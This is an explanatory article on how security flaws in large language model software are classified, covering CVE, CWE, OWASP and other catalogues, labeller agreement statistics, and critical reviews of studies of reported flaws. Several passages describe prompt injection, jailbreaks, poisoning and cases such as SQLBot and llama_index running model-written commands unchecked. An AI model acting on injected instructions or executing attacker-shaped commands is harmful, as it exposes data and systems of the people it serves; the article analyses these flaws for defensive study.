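# How vulnerabilities of large language models are classified across development and deployment

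## What counts as a vulnerability, and the lists that name them

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write an answer to a request, called a prompt. Companies have built such models into search tools, office assistants, coding environments and agents (programs in which the model can also take actions, such as sending mail or changing files). All of this software has flaws, and researchers, standards bodies and groups of practitioners have published many lists of them. The lists are hard to compare because they draw on different evidence and often cover different kinds of things.

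One example is SQLBot, a chat tool that lets users question a database in ordinary language. A language model turns the user's question into SQL, the language used to give databases commands, and the tool runs the result. According to *CVE-2026-33324 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions up to 1.7.0 put the question into the prompt without filtering it and run the SQL the model returns without checking it. A user can therefore word a question so that the database carries out commands its owner never meant to allow.

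The flaw in SQLBot is a vulnerability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the word for a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a language model system that someone can exploit or that an accident can trigger. A weakness class is the general type of defect. The class here is SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command from outside input and fails to stop that input from changing what the command does. This class is much older than language models. *CWE-89*, the SQL injection page on a site run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), links it to 27,482 vulnerability records. A threat is the harm that could follow from a flaw, such as a stranger reading the payroll table, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to cause that harm. If the payroll table does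 leak, that is an incident, even if nobody ever finds out which flaw let the data out.

Risk is harder to assign to a piece of code because it includes likelihood, exposure and impact, which depend on where the code runs. A 2024 flaw in LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other software, resembles the one in SQLBot: text in a prompt can become a harmful database command. There is no dispute about what the code does, but severity ratings differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, or critical. OSV's *CVE-2024-8309*, in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates it 4.9, or medium, assuming that the attacker has local access and that the attack is hard to carry out. Red Hat, a software company, rates it low in its *CVE-2024-8309* because the documentation tells developers to restrict access to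 the database and an attacker needs a deployment that accepts input from users.

### Security and safety

Security assumes an adversary, while safety covers both deliberate and accidental harm. An honest SQLBot user might ask for help deleting old orders and lose the whole table because the model wrote a bad command. The missing check would be as much to blame as it would be in an attack. Natanzi and Tang's definition covers both cases because it includes accidents. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public register of software vulnerabilities, are narrower. They require that somebody can exploit the flaw to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or, more loosely, that the flaw allows a breach of a security policy. SQLBot's missing check meets both definitions because an attacker could exploit the same flaw that allows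 the accident.

Definitions of a vulnerability differ over jailbreaks and false output. A jailbreak gets a model to break its safety policy, for example by providing instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. The user is the adversary, but often no private data leaks and no service goes down. False output, or hallucination, can do harm without an adversary, though an attacker can also cause it on purpose by planting a misleading document where the model will read it.

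OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which it asks people to report through separate safety channels. The CVE Program's rules are less clear-cut. They forbid assigners to decide whether to assign an identifier based only on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence. But they also advise against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A model's training to refuse looks rather like such a technique, which would exclude many jailbreaks, but this is an inference, and an assigner could reasonably argue otherwise.

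People also confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which means causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or document that the application later feeds to the model. Some jailbreaks use prompt injection, but an attacker can also use it to steal data or misuse a tool without bypassing the safety policy. The effects of a jailbreak depend on what the model can access, and a jailbreak that leads the model to take harmful actions is a security problem by any definition. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak in a chatbot without tools may produce forbidden text, while an agent with access to files and mail may act on the same words, for example by changing a document or sending a message.

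### How a language model system is made and used

Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a large language model into eight stages, starting with data collection, when developers may gather private information or documents that someone has planted. In pretraining, developers use the collected text to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model may memorise rare passages that a stranger can later extract. Post-training then combines fine-tuning on selected examples with alignment, which uses human preferences among other signals to make the model helpful and teach it what to refuse. Bad examples or feedback at this stage can weaken those refusals, and so can fine-tuning by a customer later.

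The developer then packages the weights with supporting files and code, and distributes the package. A tampered package can run an attacker's code on the machine that loads it. Application builders usually add retrieval, which looks up documents and puts them into the prompt, and sometimes a memory that persists between conversations. Users send prompts, and the model calls tools. If the builder has given the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs, practitioners call the problem excessive agency. Throughout, someone has to monitor the system, update it and be able to roll it back.

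Their eight stages end with maintenance. IBM defines the lifecycle as running from conception through retirement, and other bodies divide it differently. MIT's *AI Lifecycle Stages*, for example, uses six stages from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Retirement belongs in the lifecycle because software stays in use after its maker stops supporting it. The CVE Program tells assigners to keep numbering flaws in unsupported products and to tag the records when no fixes will come, though it does not treat the end of support as a vulnerability in itself.

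Classifying vulnerabilities by stage is useful because one term can cover quite different problems. Poisoning, for example, means tampering with training data, feedback or retrieved documents to change a model's behaviour. An operator can delete a poisoned document from a retrieval store, but if the document was used in pretraining, deleting it does not remove its effect on the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* similarly argues that advice should change with the phase because adversaries target different components in each.

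A stage label can be ambiguous, though. SQLBot's developers introduced their flaw when they connected the model to the database, an attacker exploits it through the prompt, and the damage happens when the tool runs the command. Anyone classifying the flaw by stage has to choose whether to go by when it was introduced, when it is exploited, or when it does damage.

### The public lists

Work on language model flaws often uses six shared vocabularies. One is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a register run by the CVE Program. Authorised organisations, many of them the makers of the affected products, assign an identifier to each disclosed vulnerability and publish a short record. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the total at 327,000 records. Coverage depends on which vulnerabilities these organisations choose to number.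 OpenAI generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, so a vulnerability in a hosted chatbot may appear and be fixed without a CVE record.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists classes of weakness. Version 5.0, announced on October 28 in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), has 956 of them. Very few concern AI. In April 2026, MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, which collected the relevant classes, held 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Only four of the 17 are specific to AI: poor handling of inputs altered to fool a recognition system, failure to validate a generative model's output, prompts that leave the model unable to tell the developer's directives from the user's input, and unsafe settings for running a model. The other 13 are familiar software defects such as command injection and missing authorization.

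MITRE explains the proportion by noting that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. The CVE Program's AI working group likewise stressed to the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves, according to the Board's minutes. NVIDIA, which has an interest in the answer because it sells AI hardware and software, applies this even to attacks that copy a model by querying it, which it attributes to weaknesses in the surrounding service's access control and output handling. This argument is persuasive for SQLBot but less so for the leaking of training data. There, NVIDIA itself points to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, and no change to the surrounding service removes that from the weights.

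GitHub, the code-hosting company, publishes security advisories, each describing a vulnerability in a named package. CERT.dk's *GHSA-45pg-36p6-83v9* (2024) reproduces the advisory for the LangChain flaw, with a description, a severity (low), dates, and a link to the matching CVE entry. An advisory and a CVE record often describe the same flaw, so anyone counting vulnerabilities across both collections has to remove duplicates.

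MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used to attack AI systems, grouped by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. Both have an entry for prompt injection. *Prompt Injection*, a page on a personal website, lists the identifiers for these entries.

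The OWASP LLM Top 10 comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community of practitioners whose votes help set the list's ranking. Four of the ten risks in the 2025 edition are prompt injection, the poisoning of data or models, and leaks of either sensitive information or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The other six are excessive agency, misinformation, improper output handling, supply chain problems, unbounded consumption of computing resources, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. (An embedding is a list of numbers that a system uses to compare texts for similarity.) SQLBot fits improper output handling well. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends parameterized queries, which fix the form of a database command in advance and let outside input fill only certain slots. This suits an application where the model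 supplies a value, but it helps much less in SQLBot, where the model writes the whole command.

| List | What one entry describes | An entry close to the SQLBot or LangChain flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One disclosed vulnerability | CVE-2026-33324 |
| CWE | A weakness class | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| GitHub advisories | A vulnerability in a named package | GHSA-45pg-36p6-83v9 |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's technique | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection |
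| NIST AI 100-2 | A type of attack, with mitigations | NISTAML.018, Prompt Injection |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | A broad risk | LLM05:2025, Improper Output Handling |

### What a taxonomy needs

Anyone who sorts and counts flaws must first decide what counts as one flaw. Under the CVE Program's rules, two flaws should get separate numbers if developers can fix them independently, and a single number if the assigner is unsure. If fifty products share the same vulnerable code, they share one number. But if a library function can be used safely and fifty products each use it unsafely, each known case gets its own number. The same design mistake may therefore appear in the register once or fifty times, depending on where the fix belongs, which affects any percentage calculated from the register.

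A taxonomy also needs a basis for dividing its entries. MITRE describes a weakness by features such as the behaviour that goes wrong, the resource it affects and the technology involved, and it arranges weaknesses by how abstract they are. The levels in MITRE's *CWE Glossary* run from "pillars", the most general, through classes and bases to variants, which belong to a particular kind of product. Dividing by lifecycle stage, by the attacker's technique or by the resulting harm would be just as legitimate, but mixing these approaches makes categories overlap. In the OWASP list, prompt injection is a technique, misinformation is an outcome, the supply chain is a place where things go wrong, and excessive agency is a design fault, so one event can easily belong under all four. This overlap does little harm in a list meant to raise awareness, but it makes it harder to count incidents by category.

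MITRE also has trouble distinguishing attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath, as it acknowledged in its April 2026 notes. For example, in the April 2025 version of *CWE-1426*, the entry for unvalidated model output, MITRE discouraged analysts from assigning real vulnerabilities to the entry, called prompt injection an attack that works against many different weaknesses, and sent most cases of it to the older class for command injection. Yet MITRE allows analysts to use *CWE-1427*, a newer and narrower class for badly separated prompts, with a warning that jailbreaks and indirect injection may have some other root cause. Two careful analysts could therefore follow MITRE's guidance and file the same flaw under different numbers. Something similar happened with the LangChain flaw, which INCIBE lists under injection in general and OSV lists under SQL injection.

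Part of the disagreement goes away if an item may carry several labels. SQLBot has a prompt that an attacker can subvert and an output that nobody checks. MITRE calls such a sequence a chain, in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next. The CVE Program permits several types on one record. Natanzi and Tang avoid treating attack names as mutually exclusive, since a single attack may start in a poisoned document, leak the hidden prompt and end in the misuse of a tool. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched the ten OWASP risks to CWE and needed five classes for prompt injection alone. They found none for misinformation because, they say, it comes from the way models generate text and not from a fault of implementation. The closest class on MITRE's list is probably the one for unsafe model settings, but it covers only errors that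 come from those settings. With multiple labels, shares no longer add up to 100 per cent, so comparing them with figures from a single-label study is misleading.

### Measuring whether labellers agree

If two people sort the same flaws independently and reach different results, the categories are probably unclear. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

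kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labellers go through 100 flaws and decide whether each involves prompt injection. Both say yes to 45 and both say no to 45. They disagree on the other 10, with each labeller saying yes to five of them. Observed agreement is therefore 0.90. Each labeller says yes half the time, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both say no in another 0.25, for an expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

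Now suppose the same labellers look for poisoning, which is rare. They again agree on 90 flaws out of 100, but both say yes to only one and no to the other 89. Each labeller says yes six times, so chance agreement is now 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887, and kappa falls to 0.11.

In 2008, the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, an alternative to kappa that keeps its formula but changes the estimate of chance agreement. Kappa's estimate is calculated as if both people label everything at random, each at their own usual rate, so when nearly every answer is "no", almost all of their agreement counts as chance. Gwet assumed that people guess only on hard cases, and he treated lopsided answers as a sign that few cases are hard. For a yes-or-no label, chance agreement in AC1 is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. When p is 0.06, chance agreement is about 0.113.

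| | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 1 |
| Only one says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 45 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The gap between kappa and AC1 matters for catalogues of flaws, because a scheme with a dozen or more categories requires a yes-or-no answer for each one, and for most flaws most of the answers are no. Both figures are correct. When a category is rare, kappa can be very low even for careful labellers, while AC1 is high largely because they agree that most flaws don't belong in the category. In the example, the labellers agreed on one of the 11 flaws that at least one of them had marked as poisoning. A study that reports a high AC1 over rare categories should also give this kind of count.

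## A study of 529 reported flaws in LLM software

In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) classified 529 flaws reported in 75 language model projects between January 2023 and October 2024. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label for papers that organize existing findings.) They studied the software around the model, namely web interfaces, training libraries, servers and databases. They left out jailbreaks and other attacks on what a model will say, which they thought already had most of the field's attention. About half of the flaws were in applications, and most were of kinds that web developers knew long before language models.

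### From 4,157 records to 529

To choose the software, Wang and colleagues first searched GitHub for keywords such as "LLM" and "GPT". They kept repositories with more than 1,000 stars (a rough sign of popularity), an update within the past year and more than 30 logged issues, which gave 619 candidates. Removing tutorials, books and projects that only mentioned the keywords left 567. The final set of flaws covers 75 projects, so at least 492 of the selected repositories contributed none. Some of these may be well built, and nobody may have looked for flaws in others.

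The researchers next used repository names to search the CVE list and GitHub's advisories for flaws. They also took every public report up to October 5, 2024 from huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software. Through Google searches, they found four security companies that publish their own findings: Protect AI, JFrog, HiddenLayer and Oligo. They then removed duplicates, records from before 2023, and records unrelated to language model software.

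| Source | Collected | Left, as printed | Removed by year | Removed as irrelevant | Removed as duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| huntr | 1,497 | 397 | 174 | 926 | – |
| GitHub advisories | 342 | 92 | 69 | 38 | 235 |
| CVE list | 1,729 | 51 | 734 | 634 | 310 |
| HiddenLayer | 47 | 34 | – | – | 13 |
| JFrog | 143 | 12 | – | 125 | 6 |
| Protect AI | 392 | 8 | – | 58 | 326 |
| Oligo | 7 | 3 | – | – | 4 |
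| Total, as printed | 4,157 | 597 | 997 | 1,781 | 894 |

The table contains arithmetic errors that are in the PDF of February 18, 2025 itself. In the GitHub row, 342 minus 69, 38 and 235 is 0, but the printed result is 92. The year column sums to 977, not 997. Following the totals along the bottom row gives 485 records instead of 597.

Both errors were probably accidental. There were 235 GitHub records before the last filter, and someone may have entered that number instead of the number removed. If the filter removed 143, the row leaves 92 and the whole table totals 597 once the year column is corrected. The paper also gives 7 reports for Oligo in the table but 11 in the text, and a diagram accordingly starts from 4,161 records. These errors matter little because the later results are based on the 597 records, not on this arithmetic. But readers cannot reconstruct the filtering without the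 dataset, which the researchers promised to release once the paper was accepted.

A manual review of the 597 records removed another 68 that did not concern language model infrastructure or had too little detail, leaving 529.

### How two people labelled them

Wang and colleagues labelled the flaws using a procedure modelled on open coding, in which researchers read the material first and then build categories from it. Two team members, with three and five years of experience in security research, each worked through the same random tenth of the records, about 60. They read the reports, the proposed fixes and the developers' discussions, and wrote a short phrase for the cause of each flaw and another for its fix. Each then grouped the phrases into categories, going back to the reports when something did not fit. A third researcher settled disagreements.

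Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.65 on this first batch. They then held a training session, tightened the definitions and labelled another tenth independently, and kappa rose to 0.91. It stayed above 0.8 in checks on later batches.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing the first figure. The second, a kappa of 0.91, shows only that two people who had just talked through the categories could apply them in the same way to about 60 flaws. An outsider working from the written definitions might do worse. The researchers also labelled six things about each record: its relevance, the stage affected, the root cause, the impact, the state of the fix, and whether similar flaws had appeared before. They give one kappa for all six. A flaw's root cause is often harder to determine than whether it has a patch, so the agreement on root causes could be well below 0.91.

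Their root-cause scheme also relies less on open coding than the procedure suggests. They grouped the flaws by CWE number, and the category names largely match the "pillars" at the top of MITRE's list. This strongly affects the root-cause results.

### Where the flaws are

Wang and colleagues sorted each flaw into one of three layers, according to the component it affects. The data layer holds the tools that index documents, turn them into embeddings and store them for retrieval. The model layer is the software for training, compressing, monitoring and running models. The application layer includes the user interface and the code that links model calls to each other and to outside tools. The layers are divided into 13 "lifecycle stages", though most of these are kinds of software rather than stages.

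The application layer has 266 flaws (50.3 per cent), the model layer 226 (42.7 per cent) and the data layer 37 (7.0 per cent). The researchers' explanation is that flaws gather where a system meets outside input or runs complicated operations. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the list of affected projects suggests another explanation. Four projects account for 178 of the 529 flaws, or 34 per cent:

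- AnythingLLM, a chat interface for a user's own documents, has 49.
- MLflow, which tracks machine learning experiments and stores the resulting models, has 44.
- Lunary, a tool for monitoring applications built on language models, also has 44.
- PaddlePaddle, a general framework for training neural networks, has 41.

The paper doesn't break down the stages by project, but it is mostly clear where these four projects belong. Wang and colleagues describe Lunary as a tool for LLMOps (the day-to-day running and monitoring of models) and AnythingLLM as a front end. MLflow belongs under LLMOps and PaddlePaddle under the training frameworks, because no other stage in the model layer has enough flaws to include either project's. The last column below assumes these placements and shows what remains when the four projects are excluded.

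| Layer | Stage | Flaws | Without the four projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data indexing | 21 | 21 |
| Data | Vector databases | 8 | 8 |
| Data | Data pipelines | 8 | 8 |
| Model | Logging and LLMOps | 124 | 36 |
| Model | Training frameworks | 67 | 26 |
| Model | Model serving | 21 | 21 |
| Model | Quantization (compressing a model) | 7 | 7 |
| Model | Inference (running a model) | 7 | 7 |
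| Application | Applications and front ends | 210 | 161 |
| Application | Orchestration frameworks | 33 | 33 |
| Application | Gateways to several models | 10 | 10 |
| Application | Retrieval systems | 9 | 9 |
| Application | Plugins and external tools | 4 | 4 |
| All | | 529 | 351 |

Applications and front ends still rank first by a wide margin. The model layer shrinks from 226 flaws to 97, and its share falls from 43 to 28 per cent. LLMOps looked like a clear second among the stages but is now barely ahead of orchestration frameworks, the libraries that chain model calls together. Wang and colleagues' statement that LLMOps and training "also exhibit significant security risks" largely describes MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle.

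The order of the two large layers depends even more on which projects are included. Without AnythingLLM alone, the model layer has more flaws than the application layer (226 versus 217). Removing any of the other three projects instead widens the application layer's lead. A ranking that one project can reverse is little evidence of which layer is weaker in general.

A few projects also heavily influence the counts by programming language. JavaScript and TypeScript account for 123 flaws (23.2 per cent). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the languages' use in user-facing work, but 93 of the 123 come from AnythingLLM and Lunary. PaddlePaddle has 41 of the 47 flaws in C++. Python has the most flaws, 265 according to the paper's text, though the projects in its table add up to 255.

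None of this makes the individual records wrong. AnythingLLM had 49 reported flaws, and a company that runs it should care about all of them. But it would be a mistake to read the shares as odds and assume that a flaw in another product has a 43 per cent chance of being in the model layer.

### What caused them

The figures in the rows of the root-cause table also do not add up to the totals printed beside them.

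| Root cause | Headline figure | Sum of the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Improper control of a resource | 242 (45.7%) | 226 (42.7%) |
| Improper neutralization | 133 (25.1%) | 133 (25.1%) |
| Improper access control | 65 (12.3%) | 76 (14.4%) |
| Calculation and exception errors | 14 (2.6%) | 14 (2.6%) |
| Other | 75 (14.2%) | 80 (15.1%) |
| Total | 529 | 529 |

Each column adds up to 529. The researchers most likely relabelled some flaws late in the work and updated only part of the paper. The named causes rank in the same order either way.

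Resource control, the largest category, covers failures to manage resources such as files, memory and connections while a program uses them. Of the 226 flaws listed under it, 130 are path traversal, in which a program builds a file path from outside input and so lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Another 45 let outside input decide which web address or other resource the program will use. Only 24 concern running out of resources, missing checks for unusual conditions, or reading beyond the end of a block of memory. These counts don't really support Wang and colleagues' explanation that the category is large because of the scale and complexity of the resources language models need.

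Path traversal is in the resource control category because MITRE files it there. It could equally be classed under neutralization, as a failure to clean up input, since Wang and colleagues describe it as happening when a program does not properly sanitize the paths a user supplies. If the 130 path traversal flaws were moved, neutralization would have 263 flaws (about 50 per cent) and resource control would have 96 (18 per cent). The study's leading root cause therefore depends on how MITRE classifies path traversal, which has nothing to do with language models.

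A smaller group of 27 flaws in the same category has more to do with AI. These flaws come from unsafe deserialization, which means loading a saved file in a format that can run code as it opens. Several common model formats work this way. One example is a flaw in the code that loads saved checkpoints in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should treat the model itself as untrusted input. They add that this is awkward for taint analysis, which tracks untrusted data through a program. The starting points in a web application, such as form fields, are well known, but model files come from many places and by many routes, and existing tools mostly have no rule for recognising them.

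Neutralization flaws are failures to make input harmless before passing it to something that will interpret it. The most common are familiar types: 33 cases of cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that another user's browser then runs), 29 of code injection and 26 of operating system command injection. Another 11 are SQL injection.

The remaining large group consists of 28 flaws in which software fails to check a model's output, a weakness MITRE lists as CWE-1426. Wang and colleagues cite the LangChain flaw from 2024 as one example. In another, the library llama_index ran Python code that the model had written, so anyone who could shape the prompt could run commands on the server. In a third, the chat interface LoLLMs displayed model output in the browser without sanitizing it.

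These 28 prompt injection flaws are 21 per cent of the injection category but only 5 per cent of the whole set, so prompt injection does not dominate the reported flaws in this software. The count is uncertain because each flaw has a single label, and some of the 28 could equally have been labelled as SQL injection or another older class. Other labellers might have counted 15 or 40 from the same records.

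Access control flaws let people do things that their role should not allow. In Lunary, for instance, a user removed from an organization could still edit its prompt templates with an old login token. Wang and colleagues point out that such flaws are common because many developers assume that people will run these tools on a private machine, but people then put them on open networks.

The study also aimed to compare language model software with older deep learning systems. It discusses why flaws are hard to detect but gives no counts from other software, so it cannot show whether path traversal's share, a quarter of the flaws, is unusual.

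### Fixes that did not hold

Of the 529 flaws, 300 (56.7 per cent) had a fix. Wang and colleagues read the code changes and found that 24 of the fixes, or 8 per cent, had failed and led to 34 further flaws. Path traversal had the most, with 11 failed fixes and 16 recurrences. Injection had six failed fixes and nine recurrences, four of which followed from a single bad fix for unchecked model output.

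In llama_index, for example, the first patch blocked model-written code that contained certain patterns. Someone then found that harmful code could be written without those patterns, and the flaw received a new CVE number. Blocking patterns is a poor defence because a model can write the same program in many ways. MLflow's developers had similar trouble with a check on file paths. After the patch, the software still decoded paths too many times, so a disguised path could get through.

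The 8 per cent is best read as a minimum, because a failed fix becomes known only after somebody tests it and reports the problem. If the 529 flaws include all 34 recurrences, as the paper implies, about one in 16 is a recurrence of an earlier flaw.

A second study found a similar proportion of flaws without any fix. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, gathered 6,427 reports from huntr and found that developers had fixed 50.5 per cent of the AI and machine learning flaws that had a severity rating, compared with 99.7 per cent for other open-source software. They take the gap as a sign that AI flaws are more complex to repair.

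The difference in repair rates may instead reflect when the reports were published. The reports on other software run from September 2021 to September 2023, and the AI reports start where those end. Around that time, huntr was telling its users that it wanted to change its review process so that it could publish reports when a project's maintainers did not respond. If unfixed flaws had mostly stayed private until then, almost all the flaws in the older public reports would be fixed. Developers have also had more time to patch the older flaws. So the 56.7 per cent in the larger study is probably a fair description of its own records but weak evidence that AI developers are unusually bad at repairs.

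### What the bounties reward

Huntr supplied 397 of the 597 records that Wang and colleagues labelled, or two thirds. They later dropped 68 records but do not report how many of these came from Huntr, so its share of the final 529 lies between 62 and 75 per cent. The study therefore largely covers flaws that people reported to one platform, which paid for some discoveries and not for others.

Until 2023, huntr took reports on all kinds of open-source software. Protect AI, which sells security products for AI, bought it that August. Huntr then restricted new bounties to AI and machine learning projects on its own list and said it might pay up to ten times as much for flaws that let someone read or write a model or its training data. A path traversal flaw in a tool that stores models fits that description well. The premium could have increased the number of reports for both the leading type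 of flaw and the second-ranked stage, LLMOps, which includes MLflow.

Attention also came in bursts. Protect AI announced monthly contests, the first of them on Hugging Face's Transformers. Protect AI's *march vulnerability report* presented nine valid findings and described those in AnythingLLM as the most interesting. SC Media, a security news site, covered another batch in which two of the most severe flaws were in Lunary. AnythingLLM and Lunary are two of the four projects that weigh heavily on the stage counts. Their code may have been worse than average, or researchers may have searched them more closely because someone had just been paid for finding a flaw there. The counts cannot separate these two explanations.

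Huntr's rules on what it accepts also favour servers and web interfaces over training libraries. As of September 2025, huntr warned in its *Participation Guidelines* that staff would probably mark many flaws in locally installed libraries as informational unless an attacker could reach them over a network. It also ruled out flaws in live websites. Yet the Transformers flaw that Wang and colleagues cite and a memory flaw in PaddlePaddle were both reported through huntr, and people install both libraries locally. Either the rule on local libraries came later or huntr made exceptions, so during the study period the list of eligible projects and the size of the payments probably mattered more than it did.

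The application layer leads the model layer by 40 flaws, about a tenth of the number huntr supplied, so a modest shift in what bounty hunters chose to examine would have been enough to reverse the order. The data layer is much further behind, but its position is not secure either, because a single vector database with as many reports as PaddlePaddle would more than double the layer's count. Among the 13 stages, first place for applications and front ends is much more secure, since 161 flaws remain there even without AnythingLLM. That ranking still partly reflects how many such projects huntr chose to list.

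Leaving huntr out would not have solved the problem, because the CVE list also contains much of the bounty hunters' work. After filtering by year and relevance, Wang and colleagues had 361 records from the CVE list, and they removed 310 of them as duplicates of records from other sources. Many of those were probably huntr reports, because huntr obtains CVE numbers for flaws it validates. The same goes for Protect AI, whose relevant reports were nearly all duplicates.

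Ayala and Garcia also found path traversal to be the most common type, at 11.3 per cent of AI flaws, but they drew on huntr too, so their result is not independent confirmation. A count of how many projects in each stage had at least one flaw of a given type, or a separate tally for each source, would be more useful, but Wang and colleagues publish neither.

A repeat of the study today would draw on a different mix of reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, no longer accepts reports that come through huntr. In *huntr.com discontinued*, it complains that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded" and suspects that the spread of language model tools is partly responsible. Huntr has said that a maintainer or a member of its own staff approves every report for which it publishes a CVE. That review should keep out most of the bad reports, but the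 number of flaws recorded for a project would then depend partly on how many reports the reviewers had time to read.

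## Security advisories for packages that use LLMs

Wang and colleagues took most of their records from a bounty platform, whereas Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, used GitHub's advisory database. They collected 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mention language model components. They labelled 100 of these with the OWASP LLM Top 10 and compared the labels with the CWE classes already on the advisories. Most of the code defects were of long-known types, such as command injection. The OWASP labels showed how an attacker could reach those defects through a model, which the advisories have no field for.

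### Finding the advisories

In August 2025, GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of the 288,604 advisories in its database, or 8 per cent, according to *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026). To review an advisory, somebody validates the flaw by hand and matches it to a package in a registry that GitHub supports, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The other advisories are waiting for review, concern software outside those registries, or do not describe a valid vulnerability. Shifat and colleagues give a registry for every advisory in their set, so the set probably contains only reviewed ones. If so, it largely misses applications that people do not install as packages.

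Shifat and colleagues found the relevant advisories by searching their descriptions and other fields for keywords. These included general terms such as "llm" and "embeddings", the names of vendors, models and frameworks, and "mcp" (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools). The 295 matching advisories affected 133 packages, which the researchers sorted by whether each would still work without a language model.

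| Group | Without language models, the package | Packages | Advisories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-associated | loses its core purpose | 84 | 226 | vLLM, Ollama, LangChain |
| Possibly LLM-associated | still works, but is common in LLM systems | 16 | 34 | Keras, Milvus, n8n |
| Not LLM-associated | is hardly affected | 33 | 35 | Wasmtime, Directus |

One researcher did the sorting and a second checked it, but they report no agreement figure for this step. About 12 per cent of the search results concerned unrelated packages. There is no similar estimate of how many advisories the search missed. An advisory that describes a bug in an agent tool without using any of the keywords isn't in the set.

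The study also stopped just before the database began to grow much faster. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories for 2026 up to late September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three previous years. One agent project, OpenClaw, accounts for 629 of them, more than twice the total Shifat and colleagues found. If the same search were run today, most of the advisories it returned could easily come from one project.

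### Familiar code defects

The 295 advisories carry 99 different CWE classes. The ten most common are all well known from other software.

| Weakness class | Times assigned |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 |
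| Inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333) | 14 |
| Allocation of resources without limits (CWE-770) | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 |

The counts for the five kinds of injection, including cross-site scripting, add up to 95. They cover fewer than 95 advisories, because some advisories list more than one class, such as both CWE-77 and its special case, CWE-78.

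Path traversal appears in only 6 per cent of these advisories, although it made up a quarter of the flaws that Wang and colleagues studied. The gap fits the suspicion that bounties inflated the share in their study, but the two studies also cover different years and projects.

The counts include the 35 advisories for unrelated packages, but leaving these out changes the pattern little. In the sample of 100, which excludes them, CWE-77 appears 11 times, CWE-78 and CWE-502 nine times each, and CWE-94 eight times. Missing authentication (CWE-306) is more prominent in the sample than in the full set.

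Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is "no evidence of new implementation-level weakness classes" in this software. Their method was very unlikely to find any, because the people who write advisories choose classes from MITRE's list, which has very few entries specific to AI. An unfamiliar defect would probably have been filed under the nearest old class, or under none. The result is good evidence about how people label these flaws, but it does little to settle the dispute over whether some of them are new kinds of flaw.

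The breakdown by registry lists 59 advisories as critical and 133 as high in severity, together about 65 per cent. (The breakdown adds up to 296, perhaps because one advisory covers packages in two registries.) It lists fixes for 237, or 80 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in Wang and colleagues' records. Much of the gap may come from how GitHub's advisories are written. Maintainers can draft one in private, prepare the fix, and publish both together, so many of these flaws would have had a fix on the day they became public.

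### Ten categories for 100 advisories

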